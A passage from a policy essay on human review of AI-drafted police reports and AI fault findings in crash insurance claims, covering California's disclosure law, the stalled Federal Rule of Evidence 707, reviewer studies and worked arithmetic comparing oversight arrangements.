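Crash scenes may also be unusually difficult for the software. The ACLU of Oregon, a civil liberties group, cites customer reports that Axon's product performs worse on traffic crashes, in loud places and when radio chatter interrupts. An officer at a crash on a busy road may face all three conditions at once.

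Under California Penal Code's *Penal Code section 13663*, which lawmakers passed as Senate Bill 524, every police agency must have a policy with these requirements:

- The report names each AI program used and prominently states that AI wrote all or part of it.
- The officer signs to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.
- The agency keeps the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
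- The agency also keeps a record of who used the AI and which footage it processed.

The third requirement is the most useful because it lets someone compare the draft with the signed version. In July 2025 the digital rights group EFF found that Draft One kept no record of which words the AI had written, so nobody could count how often officers corrected it. A California agency can now count those corrections and could see, for instance, that an officer signed 50 drafts in a row without changing a word. A supervisor would then have a good reason to compare a few with the footage, though the drafts may all have been accurate.

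The signature offers less protection. Officers usually arrive after a crash, so they can confirm what a witness told them but not that the light was green. The law's definition of AI covers software that drafts narratives from camera footage or an officer's dictation, but it may not cover an ordinary chatbot into which an officer types rough notes, or software that interprets recorder data. The section also doesn't require the agency to give the drivers the first draft.

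California bars crash reports from trials over the crash, so a report's narrative has most of its effect earlier, when the insurer makes an offer. The law review article *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* explains that in criminal cases, police reports influence charging decisions, pretrial detention and plea bargains. A mistake in the report can therefore cause harm even if the case never reaches trial.

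In August 2026, police in three Wyoming cities were testing AI for reports and evidence, although no state law specifically required them to keep the original draft or disclose the AI's role. Departments in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, had deliberately switched off their software's transparency settings, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*. Some police chiefs didn't know which reports AI had drafted, because officers were pasting its text into reports and presenting them as their own. Grigg (2026) reports in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Tempe, emailed police agencies in November 2026 about disclosing AI use in written narratives.

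### Machine evidence in US courts

If the motorcyclist's case reached a US federal court, the test for the model's output would depend on who presented it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert who relies on AI must show that the method is reliable. An adjuster who ran the program and read out "30%" might not have to, because the rule covers expert testimony. In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

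The proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to AI output offered without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the judge who chairs the drafting committee, sets out the latest version. The insurer would have to show that the output would help the jury, rested on sufficient data, and came from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. It would also have to give the motorcyclist reasonable notice. Normally it would need an expert to explain how the system produced the result, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

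The draft committee note lists what judges should consider, including whether:

- the training data represent the people in the case
- someone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- the system keeps records that let others reproduce or audit its output
- independent evaluators have tested it, and the other side can get access to it

If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude the answer unless an expert can show that the system has a low error rate.

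These questions would be hard to answer for several systems in this field. The Michigan researchers tested their recorder system only on rear-end crashes, so the tests only weakly support using it on left-turn crashes. Developers mostly tested video models against annotators or other AI models, so a judge couldn't learn from those tests how often a model is wrong about fault.

The public comment period ended in February 2026. In May the committee chose not to advance the rule, and its parent committee agreed in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version is now more than three years from taking effect. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

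The American Association for Justice, whose members often represent injured people, called the proposal's original wording too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee responded by replacing "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" in its redraft. Other critics think there is no problem to solve yet, but the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

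Bellin would treat an AI's statement as hearsay, like a person's out-of-court remark, so a witness generally couldn't repeat it unless an exception applied. The committee thinks hearsay rules fit poorly, because their remedy is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin's approach would at least stop the adjuster from reading out "30%" without explanation. But the useful questions about that number concern training data and error rates, which an expert is most likely to be able to answer, so the committee's approach seems better suited to crash cases. Many of those cases are in state courts, though, and the states haven't agreed on a solution.

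### What reviewers catch

All of these rules depend on the reviewer being able to tell when AI output is wrong. Ian Adams and colleagues tested this with police reports in *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report* (2026). They asked 92 police supervisors, who averaged about 22 years of approving reports, to assess 80 reports without telling them that officers had written 20 with the AI tool Draft One. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, by a margin that would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, according to SmarterArticles. But they did no better than chance at identifying which reports AI had helped to write.

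It is mildly encouraging that these very experienced reviewers noticed a difference in quality. However, giving a report a low rating doesn't correct it, and supervisors who can't recognise AI-assisted reports won't know which ones need a closer look unless officers disclose that they used AI.

The draft can also affect the officer's memory. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report. Errors in the report distorted their memory and perception of the incident. The same team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), reports that two safeguards, one of which was actively reviewing the report, gave only partial protection.

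The participants only read about the incident, so an officer who was at the scene may have a stronger memory. But the finding weakens the California law's basic assumption that the officer who signs can compare the draft with what happened, because reading the draft may have changed what the officer remembers. Writing a few notes before opening the draft would be an easy precaution.

Reviewers can become less careful when flagging an error creates extra work for them. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people AI suggestions to check. Participants who had to correct any error they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Those who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. An insurer could similarly discourage careful checking if it makes adjusters write a justification when they overrule the model but not when they accept its suggestion.

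Training isn't a complete answer either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

In one of the clearest tests of whether experience helps people catch AI errors, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a rating that supposedly came from AI. When the rating was wrong, the least experienced group still gave the right answer about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. When it was correct, both groups were right about 80% of the time. These results may not carry over to reviewing crash video, and nobody appears to have run a comparable test with insurance adjusters.

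### When checking adds errors

Reviewers also sometimes overrule the AI when it is right. Suppose a system makes 10,000 findings of fault, of which 500 are wrong, and a reviewer checks them all and wrongly reverses 1% of the 9,500 correct ones:

| Share of errors caught | Errors missed | Correct findings reversed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 95 | 295 |
| 19% | 405 | 95 | 500 |
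| 15% | 425 | 95 | 520 |

The first reviewer removes two-fifths of the errors. The last one leaves more errors than there were before, even though someone has checked every file. The reviewer breaks even at

catch rate = reversal rate × (1 − error rate) / error rate

which here is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 19%. The least experienced radiologists were barely above that.

By this formula, the more accurate the model, the larger the share of its errors a reviewer must catch to break even. If he reverses 1% of correct findings, he has to catch 99% of the errors when 1% of findings are wrong, but only 4% when 20% are wrong. An agency that upgrades its model should therefore test its reviewers again, because a check that improved the old model's findings could make the new model's findings worse. Reviewers might overrule a better model less often, though, which would reduce the share of errors they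 need to catch.

These totals count all errors equally, although some are more serious than others. A reviewer who misses many small errors in damage-only claims but reliably catches a finding against the wrong driver in a fatal crash could be worth having even with a total above 500.

### Green's objection

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks that many oversight rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, since they defer to bad advice and overrule good advice. He concludes that the policies create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and to blame frontline staff when something goes wrong.

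The ACLU makes a similar point about police reports, calling AI drafting a trap for the officers who have to check the drafts. If the motorcyclist's report turns out to be wrong, the officer, not the company that sold the software, will have signed a statement that its facts were true.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before it adopts a system. The public should then be able to review the plan and approve or reject it.

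People can be good at some kinds of checking. In Queensland, the vendor's staff reject about 95% of the images that the camera software flags, but they answer a simple question about a photograph and expect most flags to be wrong. An adjuster who checks a model that is right 95% of the time has a harder question to answer and much less reason to suspect an error.

Another argument is that a human decision has value beyond accuracy because a person can be lenient, as a critic of the Athens cameras pointed out. This is a good argument for a hearing in which the driver can speak, but it does little to support a sign-off by someone who sees only the file.

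The most serious disagreement is about what would happen without the rule. A weak check may be better than nothing if the police or insurer would use the system anyway, provided the check clears the break-even point. But if people accepted the system because they were promised human review, the rule has done the damage Green describes. Both probably happen, and outsiders would find it difficult to tell them apart.

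Sarah Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They argue that oversight can work if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to do the job, and the right intentions. An insurer could check most of this by finding out whether the adjuster can change the 30%, whether she opened the original video, and how many files she had already closed that day.

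This answers Green only if someone does the checking, and he is right to ask for the evidence first. An insurer can gather it inexpensively by putting 100 closed claims with known errors into the adjusters' queue and counting how many they catch. Public approval makes more sense for a police force than for a private insurer, but an insurance regulator could reasonably ask to see the result.

### Comparing the options

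The same 10,000 findings can be used to compare different arrangements. Assume that a quick check takes ten minutes and catches 60% of errors, and that a full assessment takes 30 minutes and catches 80%. Both wrongly reverse 1% of correct findings.

| Arrangement | Staff hours | Errors left | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick sign-off on every case | 1,667 | 295 | Every case waits |
| Quick check of the least certain fifth | 333 | 307 | A fifth of cases wait |
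| Human judgement recorded before seeing the AI's | 5,610 | 162 | Every case waits longest |
| Full assessment on appeal | 170 | 382 | Only people who appeal wait |
| Full assessment of a blind sample of 500 | 250 | 485 | None |
| Disclosure of data and method | Few | 500 until someone uses it | None |

These are illustrations, and each row depends on an assumption that an agency would need to test.

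**Review by uncertainty or severity.** The second row assumes that the least certain fifth of findings contains 70% of the errors. If the model's uncertainty were unrelated to its errors, 459 errors would remain. Review by uncertainty also misses high-confidence errors, like the few very large ones in Tamura and Shin's results. Selecting cases by severity may not find more errors, but it finds those that do people the most harm, such as wrong findings in injury crashes or wrong fault shares close to a 50% cut-off.

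**Judgement before the AI output.** A person decides every case before seeing the model's output, and another person resolves any disagreement between the two. The third row assumes that the first person is wrong in 8% of cases, about the Michigan analysts' error rate on difficult recorder files, and that the second is wrong in 10% of the disagreements. It also assumes that the first person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If a quarter of the model's errors occur because it lacks evidence that the first person also lacks, about 265 errors remain instead of 162.

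There is some experimental evidence on this design. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording a judgement first protects independence but can also make people stubborn, so a third person should settle the disagreements. The design costs more than three times as much as signing off every case, so it makes sense mainly for serious injuries and deaths.

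**Appeal on request.** The fourth row assumes that people appeal against 30% of wrong findings and 2% of correct ones. Reviewing cases on appeal corrects far more errors per hour than signing off every case, because the person affected often knows facts that are missing from the file. But it doesn't help people who don't object, and a successful appeal may send the case back to the unit that made the mistake, as in China.

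In **blind sampling**, assessors examine the original evidence without seeing the first decision. They correct few errors, but a sample of 500 cases is enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about two percentage points. Publishing the result would let drivers, regulators and judges compare systems, and would supply the kind of validation that Rule 707's drafters want. Staff may be more open about their mistakes if the sampling isn't used to discipline them, which is also the idea behind Britain's no-blame inspectors. About three-quarters of US police agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, so a state body would have to do the sampling for most of them.

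Telling the motorcyclist that a model proposed the 30%, and giving him the video and the reasons, can correct an error only if he then appeals. If disclosure doubled the share of wrong findings that people appealed, from 30% to 60%, 262 errors would remain after 245 hours of work. That is fewer errors than if someone signed off every case, and it would take about a seventh of the time. The doubling is hypothetical, but a trial could measure the actual effect by sending a letter with this information to a random half of claimants.

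A sensible insurer would combine several of these rules for the motorcyclist. His injury is serious enough to justify having an adjuster watch the video and write down a percentage before seeing the model's. If the two figures differed by more than a few points, a second adjuster would decide. The motorcyclist would then get the final figure, the evidence behind it and the name of someone outside the original team who could change it. The insurer could settle a damage-only claim over a scratched bumper automatically if its published samples showed that the model was usually right about such claims.
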